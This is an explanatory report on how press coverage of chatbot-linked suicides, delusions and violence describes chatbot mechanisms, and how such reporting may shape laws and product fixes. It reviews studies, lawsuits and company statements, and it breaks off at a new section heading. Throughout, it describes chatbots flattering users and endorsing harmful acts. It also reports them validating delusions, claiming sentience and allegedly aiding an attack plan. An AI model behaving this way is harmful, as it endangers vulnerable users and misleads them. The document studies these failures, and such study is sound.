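# How technically inaccurate reporting on AI chatbot harms shapes regulation and company responses

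## What are chatbot-linked harms, and how does a chatbot produce its replies?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Since 2023, news organisations have reported suicides, delusions and violent attacks that followed the use of chatbots, most often ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. Families have sued, companies have changed their products, and legislatures have passed laws. Most lawmakers can't inspect the systems themselves, and they learn of many cases from the press. If a report wrongly explains how a chatbot works, the laws and product changes made in response may be misguided too.

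"Mechanism" here means the chain of steps by which a system's design or behaviour supposedly contributes to a harm. If a newspaper blames a chatbot's memory for a fault that came from its training, a law that limits memory would not fix the fault. But the general claim that bad reporting has led to bad fixes is a hypothesis. Some reporters described faults correctly before the companies admitted them, and a weak fix can have other causes, such as cost or technical difficulty.

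### The kinds of harm

A chatbot-linked harm is a death, injury, psychiatric crisis or act of violence that followed chatbot use and that someone attributes partly to that use. The term does not imply that the chatbot caused the harm. Most cases involve suicide or self-harm, delusions, or violence against others.

In April 2026 a 15-year-old in Lebanon died by suicide. His father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of delusion in which a man with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis opened ChatGPT for his son's school assignment and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical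 formula. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and court filings allege that ChatGPT validated the killer's violent ideas and helped with the planning, according to *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on children's use of chatbots.

These categories overlap. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for killing him.

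The press often uses the term "AI psychosis", but Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that this is not a formal diagnosis, and that the available accounts mention delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking. A more exact term is "AI-associated delusions", which means delusional beliefs that arise or grow during intensive chatbot use. Becoming ill may also lead a person to use a chatbot more.

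Nobody knows how common these harms are. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group called the Human Line Project. Clinicians who coded the accounts found clear delusions in 102 of them, suicidal thoughts in 11, harm to others in five and deaths by suicide in four. People had chosen to send these accounts, nobody had verified them, and the coders agreed only moderately on what counted as a delusion (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The typical case is different in news coverage, where *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found death by suicide in 35 of 61 coded reports.

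### From predicted text to a reply

A chatbot is built around a language model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers make one by first splitting a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then give a neural network, a web of adjustable numerical connections, an unfinished sequence of tokens and have it predict the next one. When the prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the connections to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can continue almost any text plausibly.

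A trained model writes its replies one token at a time. Each token depends on all the text supplied to the model, including the user's earlier messages and the model's own earlier replies. This is one reason a long chat can produce replies that no single message would have prompted.

Training a model only to predict text produces a system that continues text, but not necessarily one that answers questions politely, so developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal responses. They then give it prompts, score its replies, and update the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot rate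 millions of replies, so developers commonly train a second model on a sample of human ratings and use it to score the replies.

The scores combine several aims. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its own written rules, and whether users like the reply. The weight of each aim shapes the model's behaviour, and a slightly wrong weight can produce unintended habits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. So it is usually wrong to write that a company "programmed" its chatbot to flatter people, if that means an engineer wrote such a rule. But the company did choose the scores, and it is fair to hold it responsible for that choice.

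Training also falls short for reasons that are harder to avoid. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting.

### The product around the model

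Users always interact with the model as part of a larger product. The same document says that the rules describe "the model, not the entire product", and lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the product's other layers.

Some of these layers add text to what the model receives. A company usually places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. These instructions don't change the model, so engineers can rewrite them in an evening. A persona is also a set of instructions, which describes a character for the model to play. On many companion apps, users write the persona themselves. Instructions can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them. Its hard safety rules override all other instructions, but many of its other rules are defaults that a user may switch off. For example, ChatGPT has a general rule against abuse, but a user who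 asks for a mocking "roast" should get one.

Memory also works by adding material to the model's input. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product can draw on relevant past chats, saved notes, files and connected email. A list of sources may appear below the reply, but it can leave out some of what shaped the reply. The list is not included when a user shares the conversation through a link, so people who open the link can't see everything that produced the reply.

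Other layers check the conversation. A safety classifier is a separate program that scores text for danger. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company automatically blocks replies that its classifiers mark as breaching the model's safety training. Classifiers usually miss content because they underrate its severity. OpenAI (2025) also describes a router that decides which model will answer in sensitive conversations. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also used safety summaries, which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, carried from one chat to the next for a limited time. These summaries are separate from ordinary memory, and switching memory off does not disable them.

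How strict some of the rules are depends on the account's age setting. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the company estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics discussed, the time of day and the age of the account, and that this estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. Accounts placed in the teenage group get less romantic, sexual and violent roleplay, among other limits. The company admits that the estimate is sometimes wrong.

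### One reply, several possible causes

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that she has been up all night repainting her kitchen, feels fantastic, and plans to skip sleep again tonight to finish. The chatbot replies, "You're unstoppable. Keep going!"

A harmful reply may result from the model's training. If raters preferred encouraging replies to cautious ones, the model will encourage nearly everyone, and a stranger who types the same message into a new account will get much the same answer. The company can fix this by changing the scoring and retraining the model, or by going back to an older one.

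But the user may have set up a persona last week, telling the chatbot to act as a coach who never doubts her. Without that persona, the same model would have told her to go to bed. In that case, retraining the model to be less cheerful would annoy everyone else and leave the coach's instructions in place. The company should instead stop personas from overriding health advice.

Or the product may have saved a note in the spring, when she was preparing for a marathon and asked it to encourage her without urging caution. Deleting the note, or limiting when the product uses it, solves the problem. Outsiders are most likely to miss this cause, because a fresh account doesn't have the note. A journalist who tests the sentence on one will get a sensible answer, and may conclude that the company has quietly fixed the fault or that the user made the story up.

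A classifier's failure to catch a reply is a different kind of cause, because a classifier does not write text. Another part of the system produced the careless sentence, and a filter for health risks let it through, perhaps because the message sounded happy. Engineers can lower the threshold at which the filter acts, but this causes more false alarms. If the user is 14 and the product estimated that she was an adult, the filter may have worked as designed for adults, and the error is in the age estimate.

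The words on the screen are identical in every version. A transcript can establish what the chatbot wrote, but it seldom establishes why.

Even a chatbot's developer may struggle to explain why it behaves as it does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, engineers changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous model the next day. Although OpenAI had full access to the system, it offered only possible causes. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

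### Assistants and companions

The layers that matter most depend partly on the product. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a chatbot offered for many tasks. A companion chatbot is built or used for an ongoing social relationship. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, for example, sell characters that serve as friends, partners or mentors. The persona is the main attraction of a companion product, so changing the persona rules affects most of what users do there, while the same change may affect very little of what users do with an assistant.

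California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, defines these chatbots by their capabilities rather than their marketing. It covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It exempts customer-service bots, video game characters and some other products. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can fall under the definition, because many such systems use emotional language and recall earlier chats.

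The distinction between general-purpose chatbots and companion apps is even less clear in how people use them. ChatGPT appeared in 126 of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, Character.AI in 15 and Replika in one, yet companionship was the most common reason for use, at 20%. ChatGPT's large market share may explain much of its lead. A reporter who calls every chatbot in these cases a "companion app", or none of them, will misdescribe many.

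### From event to law

A technical error is a false or unsupported statement about which system was involved, how it works, what it did or what a figure about it measures. Such errors can arise at any point between a harm and a law passed in response.

| Link | What it contains | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened to a person | Illness, drugs or isolation leave no trace in the record |
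| Chat log | The messages exchanged | The log lacks memory, hidden instructions or the model's version |
| Complaint | The allegations that open a lawsuit, which no court has yet tested | Lawyers select passages and infer motives from them |
| News report | A journalist's account | An allegation turns into a fact, or one product into another |
| Database entry | A summary in an incident database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms | Compilers usually work from news articles and copy their mistakes |
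| Company change | A new filter, feature or model | Engineers repair the layer that drew the blame, or the one that is quickest to change |
| Law | Duties that companies must meet | Drafters generalise from a few cases |

Real cases skip links or follow them in a different order. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, without waiting for a court or legislature to act. Researchers also use news reports. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) built artificial users for safety tests from an inventory of 40 sources, including press articles, so a mistake in an article could end up in the test. Chat logs are the closest evidence of what a system did, but researchers got them late. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) noted that earlier academic work had not rigorously examined the logs of people who had such delusions.

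The Lebanese case shows the middle of the chain. The boy died in April 2026. Local investigators examined his devices, and the family waited three months without information. The legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit in a press release on 16 October, and The San Francisco Focal reported it on 1 December, carefully attributing its claims to the complaint. The father says that two words, "eudaimonia" and "flourishing", came up 32 times in three sessions, which anyone with the log can check. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot's dark remarks served to deepen his son's engagement, but testing that claim about why the system behaved as it did would take the company's internal records. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another suit, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's "design" led to her daughter's death, a word that could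 refer to any of the layers.

Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 with help from the same lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints. A mistake in the shared text would reach all eight courts, and readers could take it for eight separate findings.

The California committee's own list of cases is the last step in this chain. Its introduction says that a chatbot "has been alleged" to have contributed to each harm. For one teenager's death, the committee cites a newsletter and keeps the word "allegedly". For two other deaths, it cites a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers and states as fact what ChatGPT told the users. A legislator who quotes the entry on either of these two deaths in a speech will probably leave out the introduction's caveat.

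## What do news reports of these cases say, and what evidence do they rest on?

The fullest study of this coverage is a rapid scoping review by Chung and colleagues, three researchers at McGill University and the Université de Montréal, published in JMIR Mental Health in March 2026. It examined news articles rather than patients. A rapid scoping review quickly maps what exists on a subject, without estimating how common anything is or what caused it.

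The researchers searched Google News in a private browser window to keep their browsing history from affecting the results. They combined terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI companion" with words such as "psychosis" and "suicide", ran five narrower searches, and looked at the first 100 results of each. An article had to come from a recognised news outlet, be in English or French, and describe a specific case in which a psychiatric crisis followed chatbot use. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, 48 of them from American outlets. The 71 articles covered 36 cases. Two coders read each article, filled in a standard form and settled disagreements by discussion.

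The main counts are below. The denominators vary because some entries are missing.

| What the article contained | Articles | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as the platform | 51 | 71 |
| Character.AI as the platform | 10 | 71 |
| An adult aged 18 to 64 | 35 | 71 |
| A minor | 21 | 71 |
| Chat logs or screenshots as the evidence | 34 | 61 |
| Police or medical records as the evidence | 1 | 61 |
| "AI system behavior" as the main cause | 45 | 61 |
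| Company or design choices as the main cause | 8 | 61 |
| "Alleged" as the causal word | 33 | 61 |
| Any alternative explanation | 4 | 71 |
| A quoted expert | 48 | 71 |
| A call for regulation | 51 | 60 |

An article that combined the most common answers would report that a man had died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT as a friend, that his family was suing, and that the company had announced safety updates.

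The chatbot appears as a companion or friend in 39 articles and as a romantic or sexual partner in 12, although most of the articles are about ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. These descriptions may be accurate, since people do use assistants for company. But the counts don't show whether a reporter was describing a persona the user had set up, how the model normally behaves, or how a grieving family saw the relationship.

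### Chat logs without medical records

More than half of the coded articles relied on chat logs, which are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote. Eight articles relied on family testimony, seven on a lawsuit and four on several kinds of source.

A log contains much less about the rest of a person's life. Medical records could show an earlier diagnosis, a change of medication or weeks without sleep, but they are confidential and reporters can seldom get them. A reporter with the log and no records has a detailed account of one possible influence and very little on the others. This may be partly why only four articles offered an alternative explanation. The coders found no information about the person's psychiatric history in 38 of the 71 articles. Twelve articles reported such a history, so several of them probably mentioned it without suggesting it might explain what happened.

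Earlier coverage also combines chat logs with family testimony. The Star's *Can AI be blamed for a teen's suicide?* (2024) reprints a New York Times story about 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. It includes a photograph of his mother's laptop showing his conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The caption cites his mother as saying he had become obsessed with the chatbot. The story itself calls the chatbot his "closest friend", which is the newspaper's own description.

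Many of the logs may have reached reporters through lawyers. Of the 45 articles with an entry for legal action, 42 (93%) mentioned a lawsuit. The share would fall to 59% if none of the uncoded articles mentioned one. Chung and colleagues suggest that litigation gives journalists a structured story, identifiable parties and documents such as transcripts. Relying on lawsuits also skews coverage towards deaths, which are more likely to lead to a lawsuit than harms from which the user recovered. When a complaint reproduces a log, the plaintiff's lawyers have already chosen the passages. The coding form had separate categories for chat logs and lawsuits, so the counts don't show how many of the 34 articles relied on lawyers' excerpts.

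One standard for judging these articles is *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), published by Samaritans, a British helpline charity. Samaritans asks reporters not to speculate about the "trigger" of a suicide, because there is usually no single cause. It also asks them to mention wider risk factors and tell readers where to find help. Only 18 of the 71 articles included crisis resources. The guidelines are voluntary and most of these newsrooms were American, so articles that depart from them fall short of good practice but don't break a rule.

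The charity discourages printing suicide notes "or similar messages" left by the person who died, because vulnerable readers may identify with them. Someone's last messages to a chatbot arguably count, so a careful newspaper might not print the best evidence of what the system did. A reporter can still read the whole log and describe what the chatbot did, but readers then have to trust the description.

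### Causal words

"Alleged" was the most common causal term in the 61 coded articles, appearing in 33. "Contributed to" appeared in 14 and "caused" in five. These results give limited support to Chung and colleagues' expectation that many articles would use causal language stronger than their evidence.

The choice of word varied with the source. Six of the seven articles that relied on a lawsuit used "alleged". Of the eight that relied on family testimony, two used "alleged" and two used "caused". These numbers are small, but the difference makes sense, because a reporter summarising a court document has a legal reason to mark its claims as unproven and may feel less need to do so when quoting a relative.

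The word "alleged" keeps readers from taking a claim as settled, but it doesn't give them other possible explanations of what happened. The headline may also be less cautious than the article. The coders rated 29 of the 71 headlines as alarmist, which meant stressing danger, catastrophe or imminent threat, and another eight as moral panic.

One of the researchers described the study's findings in an article for The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff (2026), but left out the press's caution. The article says that many news reports described AI systems as having "contributed to" or even "caused" psychiatric deterioration, but doesn't mention that "alleged" was more common than the two combined. It also says that only one "case" in the data cited clinical or police records, although the published count is of articles. Readers of this summary would think worse of the reporters than the data justify.

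Of the 61 articles, 45 put the main responsibility on the AI system's behaviour and eight put it on the company or its design choices. An article that blames a chatbot's replies can be correct whichever part of the product shaped them, so the 45 should not be counted as errors. But such an article doesn't help a legislator decide which part to regulate. Most of the articles nonetheless included a call for regulation. The published counts do not separate a reporter's own call from one by a bereaved parent, a lawyer or a senator.

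The press deserves some credit for quoting experts, but Chung and colleagues note that the types of expert varied widely and that articles often mixed them with legal advocates. A psychiatrist who understands delusions, or a plaintiff's lawyer who understands negligence, may not know how ChatGPT's memory works.

### Weaknesses of the study

Chung and colleagues recorded what each article claimed and, as they acknowledge, checked none of it against court documents or medical records. This is the study's most important limitation on the question of technical accuracy, because if a reporter named the wrong product, the mistake would carry over into the data. Their finding about ChatGPT is therefore only that 51 articles said it was involved. The variables they list include the platform and the persona, but not the model's version, its memory or the user's custom instructions, so the data could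 not reveal most technical errors.

The articles also cover only a short period. The search went back to November 2022, but every article in the final set appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. Chung and colleagues describe these months as a period of intensified media attention. Another possible explanation is that Google News tends to favour recent stories and they read only the first 100 results of each search. Coverage began earlier than the set suggests. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, news outlets widely reported the deaths of Setzer and of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT, in 2024 and 2025. The Setzer story that The Star reprinted is from October 2024, almost a year before the first article in the set. The counts also exclude later coverage, such as Chatterjee's (2026) NPR story, *She told no one about her agony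 except ChatGPT*, about a 29-year-old woman who had hidden her suicidal thoughts from her therapist and her parents.

The counts are also easy to misread as counts of people. The abstract reports suicide deaths in 35 of 61 "cases", but there were only 36 cases in all, so the 61 must be articles. A death covered by ten newspapers is therefore counted ten times. All ten articles about Character.AI involved minors, and eight of them reported a suicide, but those eight could describe anywhere from one to eight deaths. Similarly, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a fatal outcome, against 17 of 35 about adults. Newspapers may seldom write about a child who survives, or may have covered a few children's deaths many times, so this difference does not show that chatbots are deadlier for children.

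Comparing the news articles with the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed shows how much selection matters. Only four of those accounts described a death by suicide. People submitted them between August 2025 and February 2026, almost the same months as the news articles, so a change in the chatbots over time can't explain the difference. The support group's sample is also biased, because people who have died can't fill in a survey.

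Chung and colleagues are inconsistent about some of their criteria and counts. They say that they excluded opinion pieces without a specific case and that articles had to follow a standard news format, but their table lists eight opinion pieces. These might each discuss a specific case, but it's unclear whether they follow a standard news format. Opinion writers probably favor regulation more than reporters do, so the eight could inflate the count of articles calling for it, but not by much. Without them, at least 43 of 52 articles would still contain a call for regulation, or 83% instead of 85%. The number of articles quoting experts is 48 of 71 in the table and 48 of 60 in the text, and the number without a call for regulation is nine in one place and eight in another. These inconsistencies don't change the general picture, but anyone quoting the percentages would need to check which denominator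 they came from.

### Other studies of the coverage

Chung, Bernier and Hudon wrote in their preprint that no structured synthesis had yet examined how the mass media represent these events. Other studies look at how news and other public sources describe AI, but they measure different things.

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a comparison of AI news around the world, sorts stories by whether their moral framing stresses caution, innovation, both or neither. Words such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability" count towards caution, and words such as "growth" and "efficiency" towards innovation. The study finds a cautionary bias in North American coverage, whereas Mills Rodrigo's impression in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026) is that a few alarming stories have broken through otherwise positive coverage. A story's tone doesn't show whether it describes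 the technology accurately.

*AI as We Describe It* (2025) examines how people write about language models in health, and measures how human the wording makes them sound. The researchers take a sentence that mentions a model such as ChatGPT and replace the name with a blank. They then have another language model estimate how likely a human pronoun is to fill the blank, compared with a non-human one such as "it". The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

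Anthro = log (P(human) / P(non-human))

A score of zero means both are equally likely, and a positive score means the sentence reads as if it were about a person. "___ comforted him until morning" would presumably score higher than "___ runs on rented servers". The score is useful for finding human-like language in many texts, but it does not test whether a statement is true. The sentence about comfort might fairly describe what the chatbot wrote.

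No published content analysis appears to have checked the technical claims in news reports of chatbot-linked harm against evidence of what the systems did. By 3 December 2026, the journal's website listed ten works that cite Chung and colleagues, and none of their titles suggests such a check. One of them, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), is a much larger review that covers 119 works. It sorts them into conceptual work, mental health support, overreliance, dependence and "AI psychosis", with no category for the accuracy of reporting. Critics have faulted individual stories, as The Present Age's *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* did with a Wall Street Journal notification, but these examples cannot show what share of the coverage is technically wrong.

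### Research that depends on the news

Errors in these stories could spread beyond the newspapers' readers, because psychiatrists have used the stories as data. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes how researchers at King's College London, led by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, examined 17 cases from media reports to work out which features of language models drive delusional thinking. According to Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots may reinforce delusional thinking*, Morrin's later review in The Lancet Psychiatry also analysed media reports. A journalist who cites this research as expert support for a new story is therefore relying partly on earlier news reports.

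News reports can still be useful as early warnings. The article in Stuff notes that medicine often gets its first warnings from outside formal research, as with thalidomide, where reports of birth defects came before the epidemiological studies. Diel and colleagues take roughly this view, noting that media cases and lawsuits are neither representative nor proof of causation, but that their recurrence has drawn the attention of clinicians and regulators. Such reports can deserve attention even when they are vague about the cause, but they are a poor basis for deciding which part of a chatbot to change. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms in AI-associated delusions, warns that the media cases lack formal diagnostic rigour and that psychiatric histories often come from the media or from the patients themselves. It adds that no reported case has established that a chatbot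 caused a delusion.

Clinicians' own observations are mixed. *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (Boles, 2026) reports that John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis and a co-author of the review by Diel and colleagues, expected a surge of patients after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, but it never came. One clinic's experience can't rule out a problem elsewhere, however. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a study of a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

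## What is known about how chatbots contribute to harm?

Most proposed explanations involve one or more of seven mechanisms: sycophancy, degradation over long conversations, memory, personas, missed crisis signals, dangerous information and design for engagement. Showing that a chatbot behaves in one of these ways is much easier than showing that the behaviour injured anyone, because other causes are hard to rule out.

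### Sycophancy from human feedback

People tend to like replies that agree with them, so training a model on their ratings teaches it to agree more. A user with a bad plan or a false belief then gets encouragement, and may grow more confident, act on the idea, and return to the chatbot for more.

The best evidence for the first part of this chain, from ratings to flattery, is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and said that, as well as flattering users, it had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI added that the new score based on users' ratings and the other changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

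OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. None of them tracked sycophancy, the usual tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. User approval had also shaped the update during training.

Outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed because OpenAI changed several things at once. The update was also live for only a few days, so it can't explain harms at other times, although other versions may have had a milder form of the same fault.

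*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature. Another language model then checked whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers excluded replies that took no clear side, which left a median of only 885 replies per model to the advice requests.

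The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed the harmful acts in 47% of cases.

The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the article puts the models' rate 48% higher. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduces the chart with the gaps in percentage points, from 38 for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most. An average of 48 fits that range, so the models apparently endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 48% would mean a rate of only about 58%, so describing the figure as "half as much again" probably understates it.

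The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes.

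In one experiment directly relevant to non-human disclosure, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its flattery swayed their judgement just as much. Making the reply sound warmer or more mechanical did not significantly change its effect on judgement either.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots, so this is the strongest causal evidence for any of the seven mechanisms. But the experiments concern quarrels with friends and relatives, and the researchers deliberately chose fairly minor ones. They measured people's intentions just after the exchange and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference between groups may come from how people react to criticism. The experiments don't show that sycophancy causes delusions or suicide.

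*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe examples. In the moderate and severe examples, Claude most often validated something the user already believed. The next most common problem was false precision, such as a confident estimate of something unknowable. Claude rarely invented things outright. Reports often attribute such cases to "hallucination", the tendency of models to make things up, but a model that never invented a fact could still agree with a user's false belief.

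Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs or decisions. A scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave higher scores to replies with this potential. These findings support the link between ratings and sycophancy in a second company's product. But they concern potential harm, because the researchers seldom knew what users went on to believe or do.

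### Long conversations

On 26 August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It said, for example, that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This admission is good evidence that the fault existed, because OpenAI had access to its own system and little reason to exaggerate. But the company did not disclose how often the fault occurred, how long a conversation had to be before it did, or what caused it.

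Long conversations may contribute to harm because a hundred messages of a shared story give the model a strong pattern to continue. Developers may also miss the problem in testing. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Technological folie à deux* that developers may test with short simulated conversations, whereas some real ones last for days.

Later tests by OpenAI suggest improvement, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) put the reliability of its newest models above 95% in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A score of 95% cannot rise by half, so these figures must come from a harder test or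 a different way of counting. OpenAI gave no starting rates for the later figures, so readers can't work out how often ChatGPT still failed.

A larger outside test has a different weakness. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios, varying the user's age, sex and income. They ran each scenario with four models, producing 157,054 exchanges, about 18 per conversation. A smaller model judged that 37% of the replies it classified made the user's situation worse.

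That number is worrying, but it does not measure how much a model's replies worsen because a conversation is long. The simulated users became sicker as the conversation went on, so bad replies could have increased because of the length or because the messages were harder. The grading model also received each exchange without the earlier ones, so it could have passed a reply that was dangerous only because of something the user had written ten messages before. A cleaner test would send the same model the same message early in a conversation and again after several hundred turns.

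*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the transcripts of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It reports that declarations of romantic interest, and claims by the chatbot to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may have weakened as conversations went on, or people who had fallen in love with a chatbot may have kept talking to it. The median conversation had only 14 messages, although some users exchanged tens of thousands in total. A fix that works only within one long conversation would miss any harm that builds up across hundreds of short ones.

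### Memory and personalisation

Memory is one way harm can build up across chats. Suppose a man mentions his fear of being watched and the product saves a note of it. A week later he asks about a faulty printer, and the reply brings up surveillance. If he has forgotten the first conversation, or doesn't know that the product keeps notes, he may take the reply as independent confirmation that he is being watched.

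There is little evidence that a chatbot's saved memory contributes to harm. The most direct statement from anyone with access to the system is OpenAI's remark that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, with no sign of a broad effect. *Characterizing the spiral* proposes the term "hyperpersonalized generation" for replies that a chatbot builds around a user's own history and ideas. It cites press accounts of a man who asked ChatGPT to examine a food receipt for hidden messages and received a reply that purported to identify references to his mother and to intelligence agencies. But a chatbot can also personalize a reply using details from the current conversation, so the example does not show that saved memory played any part.

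Users can also create continuity themselves. One person in the chat-log study carried a character from one conversation to the next using a written description of its personality. Switching off the memory feature would not have prevented that.

Carrying notes forward can also protect people. OpenAI created safety summaries, which work separately from ordinary memory, because a harmless-looking request can mean something else when the user was in distress the day before. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Designers therefore need to consider which notes a product carries forward and what it does with them. An experiment that randomly switched memory on for some users and off for others would show whether ordinary memory makes delusions worse, but nobody appears to have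 published one.

### Personas and role-play

A model playing a devoted lover or a prophet's disciple writes what that character would write. The user may ask for the role openly or gradually draw the model into it without meaning to. Problems arise when the user stops treating the exchange as fiction, or when the model responds to a real emergency as part of the story.

The logs show that chatbots readily take up a role. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed at some point to have feelings or to be sentient. Most of these chats were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant, so a rule that covered only products sold as companions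 would not have applied to them. Sharma and colleagues found a related pattern among Claude users, some of whom treated the chatbot as a master or guru and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though this was rarer than most of the other patterns they measured.

These studies give stronger evidence of the chatbots' behaviour than of its effects. The 19 people had come forward because they felt harmed, and there was no comparison group of people who had similar romances with a chatbot and were fine. A language model did most of the coding, and it agreed with the human coders only moderately (a kappa of 0.566). In the experiments on sycophancy, a warm, human-like style made no difference to people's judgement, which suggests that a colder tone alone would not fix much and that what a chatbot agrees to probably matters more than how it sounds.

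### The feedback-loop account of delusions

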